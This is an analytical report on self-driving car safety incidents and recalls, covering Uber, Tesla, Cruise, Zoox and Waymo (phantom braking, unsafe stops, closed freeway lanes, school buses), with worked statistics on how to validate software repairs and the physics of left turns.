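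At 3.9 seconds before impact, Uber's car was still 74 meters from the pedestrian, and comfortable braking would have stopped it in about 67 meters. The software did not recognize that she was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared. Uber classified situations that required such hard braking as emergencies, in which its software suppressed braking for one second.

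Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because a false alarm could set off extreme maneuvers. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard and the human operator was meant to take over. After the pause, the software applied maximum braking only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Maximum braking could not prevent this collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

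If the car had braked at 7 meters per second squared from the moment the emergency began, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 17 mph, or about 27 mph if the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to build up. Pedestrians are much more likely to survive being hit at those speeds. The operator had also been streaming a television show on her phone, and Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during tests. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake even when braking can only make the impact less severe.

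Streetsblog USA (2018) cited a report that Uber had also tuned its emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. It quoted the journalist Timothy Lee, who described this as a tradeoff between safety and a comfortable ride. Needless braking on a freeway is also dangerous, so every developer has to suppress some false alarms. Uber's worst error was to keep suppressing the brakes after its software had detected someone directly in the car's path, with only a distracted human as backup.

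### Phantom braking in Teslas

The largest official collection of phantom braking reports concerns driver assistance. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It closed the investigation, PE22002, on June 29, 2026, without asking for a recall. NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), lists 1,182 owner complaints and 25,731 reports from Tesla, none of which included a crash or injury.

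Drivers typically said that their cars had lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead. Many described sunny weather and shadows across the road. NHTSA noticed that some of the pattern in Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. A link is plausible because shadows don't reflect radar, so a radar could have contradicted the camera. But NHTSA did not name the switch as the cause.

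NHTSA closed the case because the cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop, and the drivers behind kept enough distance to avoid hitting them. It also cited software updates aimed at the problem, which Tesla released in February and March 2022, and a fall in reports to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA concluded that the "demonstrated hazard" was low, but said it had not ruled out a defect.

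Basic physics supports its view of these brief slowdowns. In the most abrupt case drivers typically described, a car at 65 mph loses 20 mph in one second. A driver 1.5 seconds behind, who reacts after 2.0 seconds and brakes hard, would close about 18 of the 44 meters between them. Only a tailgater would be at risk of a collision. At a gap of half a second, the second car would hit the Tesla while going about 18 mph faster.

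After removing duplicates, NHTSA had about 25,900 reports. If each described one event and any crash would have come to light, the rule of three puts the chance of a crash at less than one in 8,600 per reported event. The number of complaints is a less useful measure of how often phantom braking happened. Complaints rose from 99 to 314 in the six weeks before the investigation opened, and NHTSA found that they tended to coincide with publicity. Some of the later decline may also reflect owners who had stopped bothering to complain.

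The finding can't be extended to robotaxis, because Tesla's drivers usually ended the braking by pressing the accelerator, and nobody in a driverless car can do that. Unless the car's software quickly recognizes the mistake, a two-second slowdown can become a full stop, the case that ends in a 34 mph collision.

### Cruise, Zoox and the rider behind

NHTSA did find crashes when it investigated Cruise's and Zoox's automated driving systems. According to its *ODI Resume* (2024), Cruise's cars braked hard 7,632 times in the data the agency collected. That count included every stop above certain thresholds, justified or not. NHTSA determined that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes in which they braked hard. Four of these crashes injured someone outside a car, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist.

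Cruise's software often braked because of something behind the car. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) explains that the software could wrongly predict the path of a vehicle or cyclist that suddenly approached from the rear, and that the car's sensors were less precise at very close range. In other cases, the software braked for a supposed danger ahead while someone happened to be close behind.

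Cruise recalled the software on all 1,194 of its cars but rejected NHTSA's conclusion. It counted eight collisions that might be related and told the agency that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. Even if that was true, the main problem was that a close follower was one of the things that triggered needless braking, which does the most harm when someone is close behind.

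Zoox had a similar fault in a smaller fleet of 258 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists four collisions, all with cyclists, motorcyclists or other unprotected road users, and three of them caused injuries. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the agency opened its investigation after two of the collisions injured motorcyclists. According to NHTSA's description of the recall, a Zoox could brake hard when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk or when a motorcyclist came up quickly from behind, in which case braking makes a collision more likely.

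One of Zoox's four collisions did not meet the federal threshold for a crash report and became known because NHTSA demanded the company's records. Zoox had updated the software on its affected vehicles by November 7, 2024, four months before it filed the recall, so anyone watching only for recalls would have learned of the fault after the repair.

Both fleets drove mainly on city streets, so these cases show how such crashes happen but not how often they happen on freeways. In the review of 78 serious Waymo crashes, one possible case of phantom braking was a rear-end collision. It happened after a car started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights for no stated reason.

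### Injuries without a collision

Hard braking can also injure people inside the car without a collision. The news site TechCrunch searched US workplace safety records and found at least 24 injuries to test drivers in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Internet Info Agency's *Waymo and Zoox Self-Driving Test Cars Cause Over 24 Injuries* (2026) reports that sixteen were among Waymo's contract drivers and up to eight were at Zoox. Most of the injuries involved sudden braking or swerving, and they included sprains, back pain and whiplash.

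According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after an unexplained stop. In at least two other cases the car braked hard for no clear reason.

Zoox's drivers said the cars stopped for road debris that didn't exist. They also described "nogo" events, in which an internal problem shut down the whole driving system and the car stopped abruptly. Better obstacle detection would not prevent those. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven.

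These were test cars, some of them modified Toyota Highlanders, and companies use test drivers because the software isn't ready. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that the injuries also increased as the companies drove more test miles in new cities, so the increase may not mean the software got worse. But Zoox's drivers told TechCrunch that the Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, twenty months after the company updated the software covered by its recall.

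A passenger hurt in the same way would be missing from Waymo's published injury rate, which counts only crashes with physical contact.

### Slowing for floodwater without stopping

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 for the opposite error. On April 20, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove in. Electrek (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek and that nobody was hurt.

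Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", where the company's cars "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane. Waymo left the space for the cause blank. The software may have treated stopping on a faster road as more dangerous, and so required stronger evidence before doing it. That would be reasonable if the hazard might only be a shadow, but driving into deep water is so harmful that the software should need very little evidence to stop, even on a fast road.

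The case also shows the weakness of braking in stages. Slowing down helps only if the car uses the extra time to determine whether it can safely continue, or stops if it can't tell. A camera or lidar can detect the surface of a flood from far away without measuring its depth, and getting closer may not help.

On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads with a high risk of flooding. It also promised "additional software safeguards", according to Transport Topics. NHTSA noted in a May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the final remedy was still in development. The restrictions reduce how often cars encounter such floods, but they don't change what a car does when it encounters one.

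### The stop on US 101

A car can also create a hazard by stopping as designed. On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo with a passenger aboard onto US 101 in San Francisco, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo was testing its cars on freeways at the time but had not cleared this one to use them, according to Understanding AI.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces the company's account. The Waymo stopped at the stop sign where the ramp meets the freeway, drove about 30 meters along the right-hand lane and stopped again where there was no shoulder. Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, two buses and two cars came off the ramp and passed it on the left.

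Then a white SUV came off the ramp and moved left to get around the Waymo. The SUV's front corner hit the side of a pickup truck already in that lane. The pickup swerved across the right-hand lane, broke through the barrier at the edge of the bridge and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain but declined to go to the hospital.

The Waymo stopped in a particularly dangerous place. A car that pulls away from the stop sign at 3 meters per second squared reaches only about 30 mph in 30 meters. Drivers would normally have had more room to accelerate, but with the right-hand lane blocked, they had to merge into faster traffic at that speed or less. The SUV's driver still had a duty to check for the pickup, as the four earlier drivers evidently did, but the Waymo forced every driver coming off the ramp into a difficult merge.

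After the crash, the passenger got out and the Waymo drove away along the freeway in autonomous mode, so the car was physically able to leave at least by then. Waymo doesn't explain in the report why the car could move after the collision but not during the two minutes before it. The company also marked the car as within its operating domain, which seems to conflict with Understanding AI's account that the car was not qualified for freeways.

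Waymo had to report the crash because a vehicle needed towing. A near miss would have left no federal record of the stop.

### The Miami on-ramp

In early March 2026, another Waymo braked abruptly at the edge of its service area in Miami and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. Miami New Times' *Self-Driving Waymo Traps Rider on Miami's MacArthur Causeway* bases its account on a passenger's Reddit post. The trip was less than four miles, but construction had closed Biscayne Boulevard, so the car headed for the MacArthur Causeway instead.

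The passenger called support and demanded that the car move. It crept a little way up the ramp, then braked hard at the boundary again. Support staff said the highway patrol would have to drive it away. State roadside workers replied that officers would not come out to do that, and that they themselves were not legally allowed to drive it. A Waymo technician arrived but refused to approach the car. The passenger sat there for 45 minutes, watching other cars swerve around it, until a flatbed truck took it away.

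This is one person's account, but Waymo did not dispute it in its statement and conceded that the event "did not meet our standard for operational excellence". The company added that it had trained more than 1,400 first responders in Miami and Miami Beach, but evidently it was still unclear who was supposed to move the car.

In both the Miami and San Francisco failures, the car reached a place where it was not supposed to drive and responded by stopping where other drivers had to steer around it. Neither company staff nor witnesses described a broken sensor or failed brakes.

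### Where a driverless car should stop

The location of a minimal risk condition matters because stopping distance grows with speed. On a 25 mph side street, a driver who reacts in 2.0 seconds and brakes hard needs 30 meters to stop behind a stationary taxi. At 65 mph the same driver needs 111 meters, and a bend or a truck ahead may hide the taxi until the driver is much closer than that.

Many more drivers also face the problem on a freeway. In two minutes and 18 seconds, about 57 vehicles approach along a lane that carries 1,500 an hour, compared with about two on a quiet street with one vehicle a minute. None of the incidents NHTSA examined involving Cruise's stranded cars had led to a crash or injury, but they were mostly on slow streets, so they are poor evidence about freeways. NHTSA concluded that the risk depended heavily on the car's location and on whether its hazard lights made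 it easy to notice.

Neither the main standards nor California's rules require a robotaxi to find a shoulder or exit before it stops. SAE's J3016 standard allows either a stop in the current lane or a maneuver out of traffic, depending on what has failed and where. A United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping on motorways originally had the car slow down in its lane, with hazard lights on and normally at no more than 4 meters per second squared. Amendments in 2022 permitted automated lane changes, which a car may need to reach a shoulder.

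The limit on braking is useful in itself because it makes a rear-end collision easier to avoid. If the taxi in the first example braked at 4 meters per second squared instead of 8, the driver behind could avoid hitting it by braking at about 4.6. The gentler stop takes 106 meters, so it suits a planned stop better than an emergency.

If a car has only strayed outside its permitted area, driving on to the next exit will often be safest. A mile at 65 mph takes 55 seconds, less than half as long as the Waymo stood on US 101. But the car would be driving somewhere its operator has not approved, perhaps for several miles on a causeway. Driving on would be much riskier for a car with failing sensors, because every extra second increases the chance that it will hit something it can't detect.

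Pulling onto a shoulder takes the car out of the lane sooner, but the car needs working steering and a clear view of the traffic beside it. In May 2024, a car doing about 86 mph hit a Waymo from behind on a Los Angeles freeway, and the Waymo's test driver took over and stopped on the right-hand shoulder, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*. A driverless car would have to make that move itself, with damaged equipment. Waymo's backup brakes and computers can stop a car, but they aren't enough for a safe lane change. Some places, including the site of the US 101 stop, have no shoulder.

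A car that can't find a shoulder could also drive slowly to the exit with its hazard lights on. At 35 mph it would still be a hazard, but a driver approaching at 65 mph would have to slow by only 30 mph rather than stop. The distance needed for hard braking would fall from 53 meters to 11, after allowing for the slow car's own movement. The slow car's sensors and steering would have to keep working until it reached the exit.

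Passengers are at risk whichever choice the software makes, because they must either stay in a car that someone may hit or, if they can get out, step out beside fast traffic. Becky Navarro, a rider in Austin, said her Waymo stopped in the middle of an express loop and would not move or let her group out while other drivers honked (Wilkins, *Passengers Alarmed as Self-Driving Car Kidnaps Them, Refuses to Let Them Exit*).

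A rule that cars must always clear the lane would cause other injuries. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a crash because of that case. But staying still can also be wrong, as it was in Scottsdale, where the teenager's foot was trapped.

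The software therefore needs to distinguish the reasons for stopping. A car that has just hit someone should stay still until it or a remote worker has checked that nobody is underneath or pinned. A working car that has taken a wrong turn onto a freeway does not need to wait in a lane of moving traffic for such a check, and its operator could authorize it in advance to continue to the nearest safe exit. This would help little if a network or software failure disabled many cars at once, as appears to have happened on Wuhan's expressways.

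## Driving into closed freeway lanes, and repairs that did not hold

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed, the opposite of the mistake on US 101, where a Waymo stopped in a lane of moving traffic. Waymo changed its procedures in April and its software in June and November, but its cars entered closed lanes again after each change. The company reports no injuries, but the cars put road workers at risk. The sequence is a rare public test of whether repairs to driving software hold.

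### From Phoenix to the June recall

On April 11, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs for a ramp closure and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. Crews had scheduled these closures. Waymo's Field Safety Committee, which reviews incidents, began meeting on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

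On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger on Highway 101, described the closure in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*: "There were signs. There were lights. There were cones." He said his car first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it until it left the construction zone and exited into a residential neighborhood. In a post quoted by SFist (2026), Slade wrote that the car "blasted through cones". In its filing, Waymo describes the cars as passing between cones and doesn't mention hitting any.

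Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On June 8, 58 days after the first event in Phoenix, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system, all able to drive on freeways with nobody at the wheel (recall 26E035). Waymo said publicly that it had found "an area of improvement" around construction zones, according to SelfDrivingCars360.

In the filing that NHTSA received on June 17, Waymo promised software improvements without giving details. In an amended filing on July 2, it said it had started updating cars on June 16, begun resuming freeway service on June 25 and finished the update by June 29. Freeway service therefore restarted before every car had the new software, although Waymo may have sent only updated cars onto freeways.

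### The November incidents and recalls

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the new recall notice quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three Waymos drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones on US 101 near Burlingame.

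The next day, a Waymo came up behind a traffic break, in which a highway patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on, holding traffic back so crews can clear debris or a crash farther ahead. The Waymo tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it, as Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide a week later and filed two recalls on November 19.

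Press reports differ on how many vehicles these recalls cover. Rivers and Hale both give 4,488 for the closed-lane recall, 26E086, which applies to the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the total from the June recall, so 4,488 is almost certainly correct. The other recall also appears to cover the whole fleet.

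The DMV and Waymo gave different incident numbers because they counted different things. The DMV cited the three cars near Burlingame and the traffic break. Waymo counted 11 entries into closed lanes from October 1 to November 9, a period that ended before the traffic break. With the 13 events in the spring, that makes 24 known entries in seven months.

The second November recall concerns intersections where a person is directing traffic. It followed a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo's statement that there were no collisions or injuries therefore applies only to the closed lanes. Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on November 6, two weeks before it filed the recall.

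### How a planner can choose the cones

Waymo said in its June filing that the software failed to recognize the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The failure to recognize signs in Phoenix is an example of the first cause. Waymo named both causes for the Bay Area.

Slade's description of his ride suggests how the priority error could arise. He told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" near a merge. Waymo has not published how its planner weighs hazards against each other, so the numbers in the following example are only illustrative.

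Suppose a taxi is traveling beside a closed lane, separated from it by a row of cones. A truck ahead brakes suddenly, and cars are merging from the other side. The planner assigns penalty points to each possible path and picks the path with the lowest total. A collision carries 1,000 points, so a 2% chance of one adds 20. Hard braking adds 2 points, and crossing a row of cones adds 5.

| Path | Estimated chance of collision | Collision cost | Other cost | Total |
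|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane and brake hard | 2% | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Squeeze into the merging traffic | 3% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Drive between the cones | 0.5% | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The planner picks the closed lane because it looks empty, but it is empty only because the cones have kept other traffic out. The collision estimate leaves out anything the sensors can't detect, which may include a trench around the bend or a worker behind a parked truck. If the true chance of a collision in the construction zone were 5%, that path would carry a penalty of 55 points and the taxi should brake instead.

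An engineer could correct this choice by raising the penalty for crossing the cones above 17 points, but only if the software recognizes the closure. Suppose the penalty is 50 points, but the software puts the probability that the cones close the lane at only 20%. If the planner multiplies the penalty by that probability, it adds just 10 points. Driving between the cones then gets a total of 15 points, still fewer than braking. The software would have to put the probability above 34% for the planner to choose braking. Poor recognition can therefore look like a penalty that was set too low, and raising the penalty alone may not keep the car out of the closed lane.

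Making the penalty infinite would also cause problems, because a car sometimes needs to enter a closed lane. A police officer may direct traffic into a coned-off lane to get it past a crash, or swerving through cones may be the only way to avoid a jackknifed truck. The penalty needs to be large, but the planner must be able to override it in these rare cases and recognize them correctly.

The same scoring can make a car speed up once it is inside the closed lanes, because it detects no traffic ahead and its stored map may still list a limit of 65 mph. This could explain why Slade's car accelerated after it passed the cones, although Waymo has not confirmed this.

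### Why closures are hard to recognize

A stored map is least reliable on nights when road crews are working. A company can add planned closures to the map, which should have helped in Phoenix. But crews start early, finish late and move their cones as the work advances, and emergency closures aren't scheduled. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety researcher Koopman argues that restrictions based on tracking such hazards are "hard to pull off in practice", because something unexpected always turns up.

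The car therefore has to recognize the closure from the road itself. Cones are fairly easy to detect, but they stand far apart. The federal *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* allows up to 130 feet (40 meters) between cones along a closed lane on a 65 mph road. A car can drive through that gap without touching anything, so software that only avoids obstacles won't keep it out. Crews also leave openings for their own trucks.

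Cones on a shoulder or around a pothole may leave the lane next to them open. If the software treats every row of cones as a closure, the car will brake or change lanes unnecessarily. The tradeoff is the same as with phantom braking, except that the software must interpret a pattern of objects rather than decide whether one object is real.

A traffic break gives the car even fewer cues, because there are no cones and the map correctly shows every lane as open. A slow vehicle ahead is usually a good reason to change lanes, so a planner that classes the patrol car as slow traffic will try to pass it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, recalls being confused by his first traffic break and staying behind the police car out of common sense. Software needs either examples of traffic breaks or a general rule against passing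 a police car that is holding traffic back.

Hand signals also require memory. If a passing bus hides an officer who has just told a car to wait, the software has to retain the instruction and determine when it no longer applies. Uber's software in Tempe failed at a similar task when it discarded its record of the pedestrian's movements. The car also has to determine whether the person waving has authority to direct traffic. Hogan points out that police might even direct a robotaxi onto a highway it isn't allowed to use.

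### What each repair changed

Waymo's first repair, in April, was mainly meant to keep its cars away from known closures. The June repair addressed both of the causes in the filing. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might already be inside one. Slowing down can reduce the harm when the car recognizes a zone too late to stay out of it.

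| Date in 2026 | What Waymo changed | Next known entries |
|---|---|---|
| After April 19 | Freeway restrictions, then better awareness of closures and response to them | Seven on May 18 |
| June 16 to 29 | Software for recognition, priority and speed; better response to emergency vehicles; more remote assistance | Eight from October 1 to November 6 |
| November 6 | Software update to reduce exposure to closed lanes | Three on November 9 |
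| November 18 | Pause in all freeway service | None reported by the end of November |

The June repair may still have helped. Waymo has not published how many closed lanes its cars passed correctly before or after it, so we can't calculate failure rates from the 13 entries in spring and 11 in fall. If the fleet met twice as many closures in the fall, its failure rate fell. But the repair did not remove the fault. The November recall also covers the sixth-generation system, so the problem isn't confined to the older equipment.

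Pausing freeway service is the most dependable of these measures, although it does not improve how the software handles cones. It also fails if a routing error sends a car onto a freeway, as happened on US 101 in October 2025. Hogan notes that the fleet still uses minor state highways, where crews also close lanes.

Koopman had criticized this pattern in June, five months before the DMV's order. He counted three problems that Waymo had tried to fix quickly while continuing to operate, and said more incidents followed each time. The problems were closed freeway lanes, flooded roads and stopped school buses. He also observed that each recall came after prominent news coverage, but acknowledged that this doesn't prove the coverage caused the recall. He asked whether Waymo's fixes had become harder because the company was relying more on end-to-end machine learning, in which one network learns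 to turn sensor readings into driving, but he presented no evidence that this was the cause.

Waymo does have advantages in making repairs. It owns all the cars, so it could update every one within two weeks in June, without waiting for owners to visit a garage. It also restricted freeway driving the day after the May incidents, nearly three weeks before its board decided on a recall. Waymo can install a repair quickly, but engineers still have to find out whether the repair works.

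### The school-bus repair

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's unusually clear explanation.

Waymo had designed its software to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had not caused the problem before a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With it, the system could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove past the flashing lights to clear the way.

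As with the closed lanes, a goal that is reasonable in itself overrode a more important one. But the engineers introduced this fault by changing the prediction software, not the rule about priority vehicles, so tests of that rule alone could have missed it.

Waymo found the first known case on September 22, through its own monitoring rather than from a police citation. On October 30, it decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release. It installed the fix on all affected vehicles between November 5 and November 17, after what the filing calls "successful validation". On December 10, it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. By then it knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

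Austin school officials counted at least five more violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A complaint quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* describes a Waymo that drove through a crosswalk and an intersection where all other vehicles had stopped, while a student who had crossed in front of it was still in the road.

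On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's software fix was adequate. NHTSA had found "a large number of reported incidents" involving school buses, most of them after Waymo finished the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The agency hasn't published the total and has not yet determined why the incidents continued.

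The fix may have helped even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it. If NHTSA counted incidents until it opened the query, its count covered about nine months of school after the fix. Suppose that 40 of 100 incidents came before the fix and 60 after. The rate would have fallen from 20 a month to about seven. But if NHTSA had stopped counting two months after the fix, the same split would mean that the rate had risen by half. Judging the repair therefore requires both the dates and the total.

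The later incidents may also have a different cause. For example, a car could fail to detect the stop arm or have its view blocked by another vehicle. The danger to children would be the same, but cars could still pass school buses even after a perfect repair of the priority error. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that NHTSA will examine the causes as well as the remedy.

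Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to see the violation and act on it. The period also includes the summer, when few school buses run.

### How many clean encounters a repair needs

The rule of three applies to encounters as well as to miles, so if a car has *n* independent encounters without a failure, its failure rate per encounter is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Counting encounters is much more useful than counting miles for judging a repair, because a million miles on open freeway provide no evidence about how the car handles closed lanes.

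Suppose a fleet meets 20 different lane closures every night.

| Claim about the repaired software | Clean encounters needed | Time needed | Entries a year if the rate is exactly at this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at fewer than 1 in 100 closures | 300 | 15 nights | 73 |
| Fails at fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months | 7 |
| Fails at fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 years | Fewer than 1 |

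A company could show within weeks that it had fixed a frequent fault. Showing that the fault had almost disappeared would take years of ordinary service, and a single failure during that time would raise the number of encounters needed in the middle row from 3,000 to about 4,700.

A few days without an entry are weak evidence that Waymo's November update worked. The eight entries from October 1 to November 6 amount to one every 4.6 days. At that rate, if the entries were independent, an unrepaired fleet would have about an even chance of going three days without one. Waymo would have needed 14 days without an entry to be 95% confident that the update had lowered the rate.

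The entries were probably not independent, because all 13 of the spring events happened on three dates. If 50 cars pass the same row of cones correctly, they repeat nearly the same test 50 times and reveal little about a closure with a different layout. The 3,000 encounters should therefore come from 3,000 different closures, in varied lighting, weather and traffic.

Evidence about school buses accumulates much faster. If each of the 3,067 recalled cars met one stopped school bus a week, the fleet would have about 3,000 encounters. A school week without a violation would put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, provided that the encounters were varied and Waymo checked all of them. Citations are a much weaker check. If police and bus cameras catch only one violation in ten, *n* encounters without a citation would only put the failure rate below about 30/*n*.

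Waymo records what its cars do, so it could publish the number of encounters and failures for each software version. Its school-bus filing gives neither the number of buses its cars met nor their failure rate. BGR reports Waymo's view that the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but outsiders can't check that without those numbers.

Engineers can test more encounters in simulation than the cars meet on the road. They can replay the Burlingame closure with the cones moved, a truck in a different place or the signs missing. They can also rerun every known failure before each new release, which might have caught the change that led cars to pass school buses. But a simulation includes only situations that someone thought of or the cars had already recorded. The school-bus fix passed validation, and more incidents still followed.

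### "Standard steps" or an "imminent hazard"

In a statement quoted by Wilkins, Waymo called its two November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". It said the closed-lane fault arises in unusual circumstances and pointed to its lower crash rate compared with human drivers. The DMV found an imminent hazard because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered places where people and equipment were at work. Groveman said the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed May 18.

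The two accounts are consistent on the facts. The filings report no collisions in closed lanes, and Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* confirms that the 13 spring events caused no collisions or injuries. But 24 entries are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. Under the rule of three, up to one entry in eight could lead to a collision, and the real uncertainty is greater because the entries came in groups. Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways, so it doesn't help either.

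Hogan thinks the cars avoid objects well enough that the attempt to pass the traffic break would probably not have ended badly. That may be right when a car can see what is ahead, but this ability gives less protection to a worker who steps out from behind a truck 30 meters away, because a car at 65 mph can't stop within that distance even under hard braking. Human drivers also enter work zones by mistake, but nobody has published a rate per closure for them or for self-driving cars, so we can't tell which enters them more often.

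The DMV's restriction will remain until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. KQED reports that the order covers testing as well as passenger service, so Waymo can't gather that evidence by running its automated cars on California's freeways. It could use simulation, closed tracks or freeways in other states. It could also have people drive past closures while the software records the path it would have chosen. This would test whether the software recognizes a closure and where it would try to go, without sending a car toward a road crew. It couldn't fully test what happens next, because once the driver takes a different path from the software's, other traffic responds to the driver.

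## Unprotected left turns across oncoming traffic

To turn left across traffic, a self-driving car has to judge what other drivers are about to do, whereas it can keep out of a closed lane by recognizing cones and signs. Without a green arrow to stop oncoming traffic, it must estimate each vehicle's speed and each driver's intention, find a long enough gap and commit to the turn. If it goes too early, it exposes its side to an oncoming vehicle. If it waits for certainty, it may never turn, and stopping halfway is more dangerous than not starting.

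### Choosing a gap

A car that starts from rest and accelerates at *a* covers a distance *d* in √(2*d*/*a*) seconds. At 2 meters per second squared, it takes 5.0 seconds to cover the 25 meters from its waiting position to the far side of a wide set of oncoming lanes. With a one-second margin, it needs a 6.0-second gap. An oncoming car at 45 mph covers 20.1 meters per second, so the turning car can go if the oncoming car is at least 121 meters away.

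If the oncoming car is really doing 60 mph, it covers those 121 meters in 4.5 seconds. By then the turning car has moved only 20 meters, and its rear is still in the way. The one-second margin would have been enough if the true speed had been 54 mph or less.

The oncoming driver can usually prevent the collision by braking, so a badly judged turn can easily end in nothing worse than hard braking. A driver traveling at 60 mph who reacts after 2.0 seconds and brakes at a gentle 3 meters per second squared arrives just as the turning car clears the lane, and harder braking leaves more room.

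Waiting for a longer gap makes each turn safer, but long gaps are rare in heavy traffic. If vehicles arrive at random at a rate of *q* per second, the average wait for a gap of *T* seconds is (e^(*qT*) − *qT* − 1)/*q*.

| Oncoming vehicles per hour | Average wait for a 6-second gap | Average wait for an 8-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| 720 | 6 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 1,440 | 19 seconds | 51 seconds |
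| 2,880 | 2.4 minutes | 12 minutes |

Real waits are often shorter, because traffic lights farther up the road bunch vehicles together and leave longer gaps between the bunches. Still, requiring a gap two seconds longer adds almost no delay on a quiet street but makes the turn impractical on a busy one. While it waits, the car is stopped in a traffic lane, where other drivers can hit it from behind or swerve around it.

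### Traffic the car can't see properly

A camera can't easily measure a car's speed at long range, because it has to infer the speed from how fast the car's image grows. Over half a second, the image of an oncoming car 121 meters away grows by 9% if the car is doing 45 mph and by 12% if it is doing 60. Radar measures the speed of approach directly, from the change in frequency of its echo. But neither sensor can detect whether the driver is about to accelerate to get through a yellow light.

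Often the view is also blocked, typically by a vehicle waiting to turn left from the opposite side. Suppose a bus is waiting there, with its front 15 meters ahead of the turning car's sensors and its side 1.25 meters to their left. The center of the next oncoming lane is 3.6 meters to the left of the sensors, so they can see it only up to 43 meters ahead (15 × 3.6 ÷ 1.25). An oncoming car doing 45 mph covers that distance in 2.1 seconds.

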